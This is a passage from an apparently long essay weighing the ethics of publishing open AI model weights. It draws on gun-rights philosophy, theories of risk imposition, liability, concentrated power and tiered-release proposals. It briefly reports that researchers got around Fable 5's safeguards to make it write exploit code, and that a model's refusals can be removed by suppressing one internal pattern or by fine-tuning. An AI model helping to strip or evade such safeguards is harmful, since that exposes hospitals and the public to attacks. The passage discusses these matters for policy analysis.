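A developer might argue that it owns the model and may therefore give it away. People who want the model might add that they need it to defend themselves against attackers who have AI. Philosophers have examined both arguments in debates about guns.

In *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* (2003), the American philosopher Michael Huemer argues that people may do what they like unless there is a good enough reason to stop them. Many people enjoy owning guns, and some need one to defend their lives. To show how serious it is to disarm someone, he imagines a killer breaking into a house where two people are staying. One of them reaches for the gun beside his bed, but the other grabs it and runs away, and the killer stabs the unarmed man to death. Huemer considers taking the gun nearly as bad as murder, even if the person who took it had never met the killer.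 He thinks a government that bans guns does something similar to people who would have saved themselves with one.

He doesn't think this right is absolute. But he thinks it is wrong to violate one person's rights just because others would gain somewhat more than that person loses. He therefore argues that a gun ban would be justified only if it prevented far more harm than it caused, and he doubts that it would.

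Hugh LaFollette had already argued for a different approach in *Gun Control* (2000). He distinguishes fundamental rights, which protect interests that nearly everyone needs to live well, from derivative rights, which we have only because they serve fundamental ones. He argues that a right to own a gun is at most derivative. Everyone has a fundamental interest in safety, but whether private guns make people safer is a factual question, and guns are inherently dangerous because people design them to injure and kill. He adds that hardly anyone thinks private citizens may own every kind of weapon, so the questions are who may have which weapons and on what conditions. He also proposes making owners pay for any harm done with their guns, even if they were careful.

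Huemer's argument applies fairly well to models in some respects. A capable model can help its owner defend herself, and she may need it before anyone has time to approve her use of it, as Hugging Face did when it turned to GLM-5.2 during the July attack. Most people use models for tasks unrelated to attack or defense, such as working on spreadsheets, so models serve a wider range of interests than guns do. A general ban on models would therefore be much harder to justify.

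The self-defence argument weakens as the danger grows. A gun might stop an armed burglar, but owning a model that can design a virus doesn't protect anyone from catching it. In computer security, a software company with private access to a model can fix flaws for all its users before anyone publishes the weights. A small company that can't get private access has a stronger complaint, but that might be a reason to give it access rather than give everyone a copy.

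The most important difference between selling a gun and publishing a model is that the model can be copied. A shop that sells a gun has one fewer, can check the buyer, and may see the police take the gun away later. A developer that publishes a model gives it to everyone at once, including the people its customers want to defend themselves against, and still has the model. Huemer defends a right to own a gun, which doesn't imply a right to leave crates of guns in the street. A law against releasing a particular model needn't take anything from the developer, which could still use and sell it. The people who would have downloaded the model lose something, as customers do when the law closes a gun shop, and they can reasonably ask for another way to get what they need.

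Americans have a constitutional right to bear arms but disagree about which arms it covers. Shore News Network's *New Jersey Attorney General Takes AR-15 Ban Fight to Supreme Court* reports that the Supreme Court scheduled arguments for 2 December 2026 on whether Connecticut and an Illinois county may ban AR-15-style rifles. Nineteen attorneys general have urged the Court to let states restrict unusually dangerous weapons. If the justices agree, the right to bear arms will be another example of a right to own something that doesn't cover the most dangerous versions of it.

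Some people want private models for protection against powerful companies and governments rather than against criminals. That is a separate argument that doesn't depend on ownership.

### Imposing risks on other people

All three freedoms allow limits when other people are in danger. It is less clear how risk alone can justify a limit, because a release that might lead to a disaster may well harm nobody.

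Some philosophers think people have a claim against being put at risk. David McCarthy defends this view in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997). Suppose I play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and the gun doesn't go off. She never finds out and is no worse off, but I still seem to have wronged her. If this view is correct, a developer could wrong people by publishing a dangerous model even if nobody ever misused it.

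The obvious objection is that such a claim would forbid almost everything. Whenever I drive to the shops, I impose a small risk of death on every pedestrian I pass, without asking them. If each had a claim against that risk, I would have to stay at home, and even there I would put my neighbours at risk, because I might start a fire that spread.

If people have a claim only against risks above a certain size, a thousand factories could each impose a tiny risk on the same town and together make it dangerous to live in. If we instead add up all the expected benefits and harms, some people can be made to bear the risks while others get the benefits.

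The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested a better answer in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Everyone has a claim not to be put at risk by others, but others may override it if the risk is part of a fair social practice that benefits the person at risk. I may put you at risk by driving because you may do the same to me, and we are both better off in a society with cars. Even someone who never drives benefits from ambulances and deliveries. But the practice also has to be fair, which is why we have speed limits, driving tests and compulsory insurance. A drunk driver can't appeal to it, because nobody gains from a practice that allows drunk driving.

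Hansson's answer differs from adding up benefits and harms. Suppose a release would save ten lives through better medicine, mostly in rich countries, and carries one chance in a million of a pandemic that would kill eight million people, mostly in poor ones. The expected number of deaths is

8,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8.

Ten is more than eight, so the release has a net benefit. But the people most likely to die would get few of the benefits, and Hansson would ask what they gain from the practice that puts them in danger. It would help if the developer gave them the medicine too, or paid for their hospitals to prepare. Other people's larger gains wouldn't by themselves justify the risk to them.

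Publishing ordinary models does fairly well on this test. Millions of people get useful software for free, anyone who trains a model may also publish it, and the risk to each person is small. Some people bear more than their share of the risk, such as patients at a hospital that can't update its old equipment. A fair practice would help them, for example by giving the hospital time and support to repair its systems before a release.

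A defender of unlimited distribution could argue that we should judge openness as a whole. Each person accepts a little danger from other people's models in return for their benefits, and we don't ask for a separate justification for each release, just as we don't for each car journey. This argument works for releases that are roughly alike. But we can often remove one especially dangerous activity from a practice and keep nearly all of the benefits. For example, we let people drive lorries but don't let them park lorries full of explosives outside schools. If a developer could publish a model without the ability to help make a virus, the people whom that ability endangers would gain very little by accepting the risk.

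Governments can also learn about the risks of driving as they go along, because accidents happen every day and show which roads are dangerous and which rules need changing. A practice that risks a single enormous disaster doesn't give people the same chance to correct it. That makes it harder to know whether the practice works to everyone's advantage, which is a reason to ask for more evidence in advance. Hansson's test identifies the people to whom a developer must be able to justify the release, including those who never download anything, but it can't supply that evidence.

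### Who answers for what strangers do?

Suppose a developer publishes a model and a stranger uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The stranger is plainly to blame, and the developer might say that this settles the matter because the stranger freely chose to commit a crime.

Gun makers say much the same. Their trade association told the Daily Caller News Foundation that suing them over shootings is like suing a brewer and a car maker over drunk driving, according to The Western Journal's *Supreme Court Allows Gun Ruling Favoring Letitia James to Stand*. A 2005 American law generally protects gun makers and dealers from such suits. AmmoLand's *Supreme Court Lets New York's Anti-Gun Lawfare Continue in NSSF v. James* (2026) explains that the protection doesn't cover companies that cause harm by knowingly breaking a law on selling or marketing guns. New York passed a broad law of this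 kind in 2021, which AmmoLand, a gun-rights outlet, considers a trick to get around the protection. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's challenge to the New York law.

But blaming the stranger more doesn't require us to blame the developer less. If I give a loaded gun to a man who has just threatened to kill his wife, and he kills her, he is a murderer and I have still done something terrible. How much I am to blame depends on what I could foresee, how easily I could have prevented the harm, and whether I had a good reason to act as I did. A developer usually knows nothing about any particular person who downloads its model. But it may be nearly certain that some of them are criminals, and it may know from its tests what the model would let them do.

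In *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es, Dries Buytaert, the founder of the website software Drupal, proposes that people should answer for the decisions they control. He observes that open weights divide control among several people. The developer decides how to train and test the model and whether to release it. A site that hosts the file can check where it came from. A company that builds a product with the model decides what data and tools the product can reach and whether a person must approve its actions, and a user decides whether to misuse it. If a coding assistant deletes a company's database, for example, the people who gave it permission to do so may be more responsible than whoever trained the model.

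Buytaert compares this to the rules on drinking and driving. The law limits how much a driver may drink, but in many American states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer may also be liable if he then hurts someone. This is a good reply to the gun makers' comparison, because it shows that the law can hold a supplier responsible as well as the user. Unlike a bar, a developer that publishes weights can't see whom it is serving, but it chose to supply them that way, as a bar would if it left an open barrel in the street. It therefore can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't know which users were likely to cause harm.

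Buytaert's principle still leaves developers responsible for releasing a model, even though they no longer control it afterward. A driver who jumps out of a moving car is likewise responsible for having jumped. The release is the one decision that belongs to the developer alone, and the last point at which anyone can keep the weights from spreading. Buytaert accepts this for catastrophic dangers. He would let a government block a release given clear evidence that it would make mass-casualty harm much easier than it already is, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model was that dangerous, though he thought one eventually would be.

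Other defenders of open source want to excuse developers because they give their work away. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces this idea to charitable immunity, a discredited legal doctrine that once protected charities from being sued. Courts now generally expect charities to take as much care as anyone else. A soup kitchen that poisons its guests can't use the fact that the soup was free as a defense. Choi grants that donated code and models do a lot of good, but doesn't think this removes the ordinary reasons for requiring care.

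Choi's argument is sound, and a duty of care would not require developers to prevent every misuse. A developer that tested its model thoroughly, took the results seriously and then published could have met the duty even if a criminal later misused the model in a way nobody had foreseen. LaFollette's rule for gun owners would be much harsher if a government applied it to models, because a developer would have to pay for harm however careful it had been. Under that rule, a small laboratory that earns nothing from downloads could hardly afford to publish anything.

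Whether courts treat a model as speech also affects who is liable for the harm it causes. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) describes the case of two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants in 1988 after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose what to eat. They sued the publisher, claiming that the book was a defective product, and lost. The court contrasted the book with an aeronautical chart, a technical tool that pilots rely on like a compass, and the Third Circuit used the same contrast when it considered computer code. A model can resemble either one. It is like the encyclopedia when it tells someone which mushrooms are safe, but the similarity to a book is harder to see when it breaks into a network on its own.

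Liability works best for harms that a developer can afford to pay for. A company worth a billion dollars can lose at most a billion, so liability deters it no more from risking a trillion-dollar disaster than from risking a billion-dollar one. Compulsory insurance would help with cyberattacks, because insurers would charge more for reckless releases. It would help much less with a pandemic, which could bankrupt the insurer too and kill people whom no payment could compensate.

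## Does the danger of concentrated power justify open distribution?

Making developers pay for the harm their models cause would discourage some of them from publishing, so fewer people would control the most capable models. Many defenders of open weights fear this concentration more than they fear misuse. They argue that if people come to depend on AI for work, medicine and education, whoever controls access to it will have a great deal of control over them. This argument doesn't rest on inspection, because it would apply even to a model that everybody already understood perfectly.

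The American blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic can use the company's models only for as long as it lets her and only under its rules. If AI becomes as important as many people expect, he thinks open weights could be the difference between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". A yeoman farmed his own land, whereas a serf farmed a lord's land and couldn't leave. A translator who depends on one company's model is in a similar position to the serf if she has no alternative and the company doubles its price or forbids the kind of text she translates.

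Nvidia and the other companies that signed the July letter make a more commercial version of the argument. They say open weights create competition in cloud computing, chips and applications as well as among developers. A customer that runs its own model can keep what it has built when it changes supplier. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", so one breach or breakdown could affect everyone who uses them.

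Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, questions how useful it is that a company can withdraw a closed model. Krikorian is chief technology officer at Mozilla, which signed the letter. He points out that this power comes from the company's contract with its customers, so the company can cut off a translator or a hospital but not the attackers Amodei worries about, who he says were never customers. He adds that two million open models are already on Hugging Face.

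Krikorian is only partly right, because some dangerous people are customers. Anthropic has banned accounts that were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. People who aren't customers can't use a company's model unless somebody leaks or publishes the weights, so the company has no access to revoke. But he is right that most of the people a company can cut off have done nothing wrong.

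### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defending computers. On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. It was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

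The order didn't apply to American citizens, but they lost access too. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The order gave no specific reasons. Anthropic later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. In Anthropic's own tests, every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose in the dispute, and the government hasn't published its evidence.

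On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, with a new filter that also blocked harmless requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future model releases and to report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. In CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he describes working with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". OpenAI meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Altman said he did not object to safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

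Alexander and the July signatories mostly warn about powerful companies, but here a government made the decision, and it hurt the company. Even an honest, well-meaning developer that hosts its own model can be forced to obey an order like this one. Nobody could have switched off a copy of the weights on a hospital's own computers.

However, the suspension is a better reason to keep a decent open-weight model ready than to publish the most capable models. Customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, and those who wanted a model beyond Washington's reach could have used an open-weight model that was already available. Those models would have been worse than Fable 5, but people had managed without Fable 5 until that Tuesday, so the suspension doesn't show that Anthropic should have published it.

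It is also a good reason to want a better procedure. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. If the officials had been right about a serious danger, being able to switch the model off would have been very useful.

### Depending on another country

A better procedure in Washington would help Americans more than foreigners, who can't vote there and whom the order singled out. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin said that American models can be "shut off at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The European Commission said the suspension further illustrated why Europe needs more technological sovereignty. In July it published a plan acknowledging that companies mostly develop frontier capabilities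 outside the EU, as Sevenard and Cook (2026) point out in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*.

The suspension did little damage in Europe because the models were three days old and few companies had built anything important on them. Andreas Prins of the open-source software company SUSE thinks it would have been far worse a few months later, once companies were using them for customer service and decisions. In Xataka's *Andreas Prins, experto en soberanía digital*, he describes a Dutch company whose main systems were in Frankfurt, on an American provider's computers. It was deciding whether to keep its backup data centre in the Netherlands, below sea level, and concluded that a burst dyke was less likely than the Americans cutting off their European customers. Prins has a commercial interest in open-source software, but the company had to plan for both dangers regardless.

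Most European businesses still put performance ahead of sovereignty, according to a researcher quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. They may be right that another suspension is unlikely. But each firm considers only its own losses, while a government also has to consider what would happen if hospitals and banks all lost the same model at once.

Global Times' *Europe's AI 'awakening moment'* describes open weights as the cheapest way for Europe to gain some independence, because a downloaded model runs under European law and nobody abroad can revoke it. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and it notes that most open-weight models come from China, so it isn't neutral, but it is right about copies Europeans already have. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* makes the same case for countries in general, arguing that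 open weights break a dependence that "lets one government switch off national capability overnight".

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

People often say that publishing a model democratises AI, without explaining what they mean. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that 75 per cent of the research papers it examined on this theme never stated the goal of democratisation. In the others, the goal was mostly for more people to have access to the technology and use it.

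Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four meanings. Public weights help with some of them much more than others:

| What people want to democratise | What that involves | What public weights contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Many people can use AI | A great deal, for anyone who can run the model or pay a host |
| Development | Many people can help design and adapt AI | Fine-tuning, for example for neglected languages, but not the means to train the next model |
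| Profits | The money from AI reaches people outside the companies that build it | Cheaper AI, but no duty on anyone to share profits |
| Governance | The people affected have a say in how companies develop, use and share AI | No say in the release itself |

These aims can conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would benefit much from running it, and someone could use it to find new poisons. But everybody could benefit from the drugs, so it might be better to give the tool to a few laboratories and the drugs to anyone who needs them.

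The third aim doesn't depend on publication either. Seger and colleagues describe a proposed "Windfall Clause", under which a company would bind itself to donate a meaningful share of its profits if they exceeded, say, 1 per cent of world economic output. A closed developer could sign this as easily as an open one.

Seger and colleagues think governance should take precedence, because whether spreading the use, development or profits of AI is good depends on what the people affected want. Sometimes they will want to restrict access, as they do with certain medicines. Seger and colleagues quote Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, who defended his company's decision to publish its models by warning against leaving the most powerful technology in the world to "a centralised, unelected entity". As they observe, he did not say who should make such a decision, and nobody had elected Stability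 AI. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, quote Seger as saying that with such a release "a single actor or company makes a major AI governance decision" for everybody.

An advocate of open weights can reply that a company that keeps its model closed is also deciding for everybody. This is true, so Seger's point doesn't show that a developer should withhold its weights. But the public can still get a decision to withhold reversed later, which is impossible once the weights are published.

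The advocate can add that a release lets individuals make many smaller decisions. A teacher who runs her own copy, for example, can decide which subjects her pupils may ask about instead of accepting a company's rules. But the release also takes one large decision away from the public. This is a good exchange for an ordinary model, because the large decision has few bad consequences, but the large decision matters much more than the small ones if the model could help someone start a pandemic.

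Seger and colleagues suggest that a company could put difficult decisions to a group chosen by lot to resemble the population, which would hear from experts before deciding. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) mentions early steps towards this at Meta and Anthropic, and proposes a scale for judging how democratic such arrangements are. But a company that runs the process can choose the question and may be able to ignore the group's decision. People under a dictatorship also have little reason to expect a fair process from their government, and a copy of the weights may give them the only one of the four kinds of democratisation they ever get.

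### Are the weights enough?

People who are free to download Kimi K3 still need computers to run it, and a few companies own most of the suitable ones. According to Global Times, European companies' share of Europe's cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and hasn't recovered. A French hospital that runs an open-weight model on an American company's servers no longer depends on an AI developer, but the servers could still be subject to an American order.

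An advocate can answer that changing hosts is much easier than replacing a closed model. If seven companies host K3 and one raises its price, a customer can move to another and keep the same model. Smaller models need no host. Users would still depend on chips, but the letter's signatories also ask governments to expand access to computing power, and there is no reason to keep the weights private in the meantime.

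Alexander notes that people with open weights can use a model but can't improve on it as a leading laboratory could. They still depend on others to release a better model when the old one is no longer good enough. The Decoder reports that Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen told Europeans not to count on commercial companies to keep releasing open-weight models, and that he wants Europe to have several developers of its own. Open weights may also weaken the leading developers less than hoped. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) expected them to increase competition among companies that build applications, but considered the effect on competition among model developers uncertain.

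Still, a model that never improves can protect its users against a supplier. Suppose a hospital gets work worth 100,000 dollars a month from a closed model. With no alternative, it might pay almost that much. Now suppose an open-weight model can do work worth 70,000 dollars and costs 10,000 to run, so that the hospital could be 60,000 dollars better off without the closed model. It won't pay the closed developer more than

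100,000 − 60,000 = 40,000 dollars.

If the open-weight model falls behind and does work worth only 40,000 dollars, the hospital gains 30,000 from it, and the most it will pay for the closed model rises to 70,000. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why an advocate should care how far open-weight models lag. They also illustrate how a model that isn't the best can still limit what the best one's owner can demand.

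This protection is weakest for work that requires the best model. A security team whose attackers have a better model can't do much with last year's model. But for most work, open-weight models that are some way behind the frontier can give people much of their independence.

### Giving power to everyone

Publishing a model also gives it to the powerful. A secret police force can download the same weights as a dissident and run thousands of copies to read everybody's messages, while she runs one to help write a leaflet. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* predicts that misuse of the largest open-weight models will come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill. This makes misuse by amateurs less of a concern, but governments have both the computing power and the skill.

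The advocate answers that a rich government can build a model, buy access to one or steal the weights. The dissident can't do any of these things, so keeping the weights private hurts her more. This argument is persuasive for a government like China's, which has strong AI companies within its reach. It is less persuasive for a small dictatorship that can afford computers but not a leading laboratory. Publishing the weights could give that dictatorship's secret police a model they couldn't have got otherwise, and whether the dissident gains more from it than they do depends on what she needs. One copy is enough for private advice or an uncensored account of the news, but it won't help her much if she has to keep up with police who are running thousands.

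Criminals can also hold power over other people. Someone who can shut down a hospital's computers has at least as much power over its patients as a company that sets the price of the software the hospital uses. If a model let any competent biologist make a pandemic virus, each of them could threaten everyone, and nobody would be freer. Anyone arguing against concentrated power therefore has to consider what people can do to one another with a capability, as well as how many people have it.

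Alexander would still let the defenders of open weights try their approach. He expects the first attacks to be small, and thinks governments will panic and ban open-weight models before anything much worse happens. That is more plausible for hacking, where attacks happen every day, than for biology. He admits that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a small one might not come first. A ban also couldn't recall the already released weights that prompted it.

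*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) grants that open weights reduce dependence on a few providers, and would allow open release of all but the most capable systems. But this would leave those systems under the control of the few companies and governments best placed to abuse them. Anyone who wants to withhold a model because it is too powerful for the public should also say who will stop its owner from misusing it.

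### Competition law and public provision

A law could restrain an AI company by requiring it to serve its customers on equal terms, give notice before cutting anyone off, and let people take their records to a competitor. Such a law could do some things that publishing weights can't. Krikorian thinks power is moving from models to the software around them, which controls what a model can remember and which files it can open. He compares this to tractors that farmers own but can't repair because the manufacturer controls the software. A business whose records are locked inside one company's software can't recover them by downloading a different model.

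But the farmers needed years of lawsuits before regulators began to help them, as Krikorian says. Competition law also works mainly against companies, but the order in June came from a government. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't build models to compete with Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts instead. A contract alone wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. Röttger would therefore tie the contracts to investment in data centres and back them with threats over trade, which might make a foreign government hesitate.

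Governments can also provide AI themselves. In late July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced AI processors, and offered 10 billion euros of public money. Seger and colleagues describe an earlier project, BLOOM, in which more than a thousand volunteers built a language model that works in 46 languages. Hugging Face coordinated the work, with French government funding. Public provision could give a hospital a dependable model without giving everyone the weights. But public provision would take years, and the patient who fears her own government won't want that government to host the model she confides in.

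So these remedies complement open weights for ordinary models, which anyone can download today at little cost. For a model too dangerous to publish, they may have to counter concentrated power on their own, and a government that blocks a release ought to be working on them already. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* counts the diffusion of power among the benefits of open weights, but says that these benefits alone can't settle whether to release a particular frontier model. Z.ai, which publishes GLM, is one of the two organisations behind the framework.

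### "Others will release it anyway"

Defenders of open weights also answer fears about misuse with an argument that Alexander summarises as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". They argue that if one developer withholds a model, another will publish a similar one, so withholding it only deprives honest people.

This is a good excuse when the other model already exists. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of dangerous biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. But DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. On that measure, publishing gpt-oss gave a would-be attacker very little he couldn't already get. The excuse depends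 on how good the comparison is, though, and two models with the same score may differ in cost and ease of use.

If the other model is only expected, a release changes when people get the capability. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that someone else will publish an equivalent model in six months, and a 20 per cent chance that nobody will for five years. By publishing now, it brings the capability forward by an average of

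0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 60 = 16.8 months.

If a developer thinks an equivalent model is "probably six months away," most of the delay it could provide by withholding its own comes from the chance that the equivalent will take much longer. Releasing the model also brings its benefits sooner, so the possibility of a long delay isn't always a reason to wait. The value of the extra time depends on whether defenders can use it, which is more likely with software flaws than with biological viruses.

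The prediction may also be wrong. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, and the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. But he also warned about AI in the same speech, and The Wire China (2026) suggests that limits on open-weight models may now be necessary.

The excuse that equivalent models will appear anyway is also somewhat in tension with the argument from concentrated power. If they are certain to appear, withholding this one won't leave the capability in a few hands, so there is less need to publish it. If they aren't certain to appear, the need is greater but the excuse is weaker. An advocate can partly answer this by pointing out that it matters who publishes. Europeans who can choose between American, Chinese and French models are less dependent than those who can choose only Chinese ones. That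 is a reason to want several suppliers of ordinary models, but it doesn't justify rushing to release a dangerous one.

A supplier can still be to blame even if he correctly predicts that someone else would have supplied the same thing. A chemist who sells poison to a man who has announced that he will use it on his wife can't excuse himself by saying that the shop next door would have sold it. The availability of another seller matters more when the sale does some good, as publishing a model usually does. Then it is reasonable to ask how much harm the sale adds, which may be very little.

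The excuse that another developer will publish anyway becomes more troubling when many developers use it. Imagine two companies with equally dangerous models, each of which would rather that neither published. If each expects the other to publish, both may do so and think they were right about the other, even though neither would have published if it had trusted the other. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes justifying each open-weight release by comparing it with earlier ones as a slippery slope. Comparing a release with a model that nobody has published yet is worse, because nobody can test that model or be sure it will come out.

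Good intentions aren't enough to prevent this if there are many developers. Suppose ten of them hold a model that would do more harm than good if anyone published it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

It can be sensible to predict that someone will release a model even when nine developers in ten would make the right decision. A developer that is more optimistic than all the others should take their caution as evidence that it may be the one making the mistake. The cautious developers have good reason to want a common rule, since their own restraint can't prevent the release.

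If a developer publishes a dangerous model only because others will, it should welcome a rule that stops every developer from doing so. It could consistently oppose a rule that applied only in its own country, because foreign developers could still publish. But if it also opposed an international rule, it would have to admit that it has some other reason for publishing.

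## What lies between closed models and unlimited release?

A common rule for developers could fall between publishing every model and publishing none. Several organisations have proposed such arrangements, which differ in what outsiders can inspect, how far a model's abilities spread, who decides, and whether anyone can reverse the decision.

### Widening access in stages

Thinking Machines wants developers to open their models step by step. A developer would first let a small group use a model through its own service, then let the public use it while watching for misuse. It would publish the weights only if the evidence from the earlier steps supported doing so, and it might never publish the weights of some models.

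Thinking Machines places hosted fine-tuning between ordinary use of a model and publication of its weights. Customers of its Tinker service supply their own training examples and decide what the training should reward, while the weights stay on the company's computers. A law firm could adapt a model to its contracts this way. The company can monitor what customers do, keep some safeguards in place and close accounts. It admits that a malicious customer can do more with fine-tuning than with a chatbot, though less than with the weights.

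Thinking Machines sells this service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend it. Its claim that hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness is plausible for the law firm, but less so for a European company that fears another suspension like Fable 5's, because a government can order the host to switch off the service.

The company would also give vetted safety researchers white-box access. It points out that researchers studying open weights learned how shallow trained refusals are. For example, they found they could remove a model's refusals by suppressing a single pattern in its internal values. This is a good argument for white-box access but a weaker one for vetting, since nobody had to approve those researchers before they downloaded the models.

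Defenders would get access early too. Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which let them look for flaws in their software before the public had the model. Thinking Machines compares this to the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw privately and giving it time to publish a fix. The head start ends once attackers have a comparable model, so Thinking Machines wants the stages to move quickly.

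Early access for defenders does little for inspection, because they use the model to examine their own software rather than to check the developer's claims about the model. Developers also tend to invite organisations whose software many people use. That is sensible, but it doesn't help a hospital that can't update its old equipment, or a company that suddenly needs a model during an attack, as Hugging Face did in July.

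### Tiers and thresholds

A developer that opens its model in stages still needs to know when to stop. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers of openness that depend on how safe a developer can show its model to be. They expect that most models could stay fully open. If a leading model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it. They compare this to UK Biobank, which gives approved scientists access to medical data on condition that they keep it secure. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without receiving the weights.

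The researchers with downloads could inspect almost everything that publication would let them inspect, and could keep an old version for as long as they liked. But every copy might leak. If fifty laboratories each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

A developer that chooses this tier should therefore be prepared for the model to become public, as Meta's first LLaMA model did.

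Özcan and colleagues would require the developer to provide credible evidence that it can control the risks. This standard is hard to meet for open weights because fine-tuning can remove trained refusals. A developer would usually have to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, or that other defences would stop people from using that ability. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too capable for any open tier, leaving most of the world without access to them.

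In November 2026, the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM, published thresholds specifically for open weights. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Under it, developers can release a green model after ordinary safety tests, because the risk stays acceptable even if people remove its safeguards. They should release a yellow model in stages or only to selected users, and suspend the release of a red one.

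The main idea is that a model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability if its developer plans to publish the weights. On a hypothetical hacking test scored out of 100, a closed developer with good filters and monitoring might tolerate a score of 60, while an open-weight developer might have to stop at 40. The open-weight developer also has to test what the model can do after someone fine-tunes it for misuse. A model that scores 30 as released but 45 after such fine-tuning would be over the limit.

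The framework also allows a model's zone to change as society's defences improve. For example, if every company that makes DNA to order checked for dangerous sequences, a model with some knowledge of viruses might become safer to publish. This is reasonable, but Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to weigh ability, likely misusers, conditions of use and society's defences in one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each, which gives a developer that wants to publish a lot of discretion.

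Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of good practice. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.ai's service, and the company published the weights last. Yet Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn new Firefox fixes into working attacks. The sequence was sensible, but it gave Z.ai no way to judge how much hacking ability was too much, or whether a two-week delay was long enough for defenders.

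### Opening older models on a schedule

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting American AI companies from antitrust law when they work together against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The companies want this protection because antitrust law forbids some kinds of cooperation between competitors. In return, they would agree to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

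The institute's main aim is to compete with China. It reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones. It blames this partly on irregular American releases, which other companies find hard to plan around.

The bargain could also help inspectors in a way the other proposals don't. If a company published a version close to a closed model that millions of people had used, scientists could check whether their findings from other open-weight models also hold for it.

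But a model that could help someone make a virus doesn't become safe just by getting older. An independent evaluation should catch such a model, but then nobody can promise that a release will happen on time. The institute admits that only a narrow range of models is strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and harmless to the companies' intellectual property. A company that cared more about secrecy than about cooperating with its rivals could also refuse the bargain.

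### Removing dangerous knowledge in training

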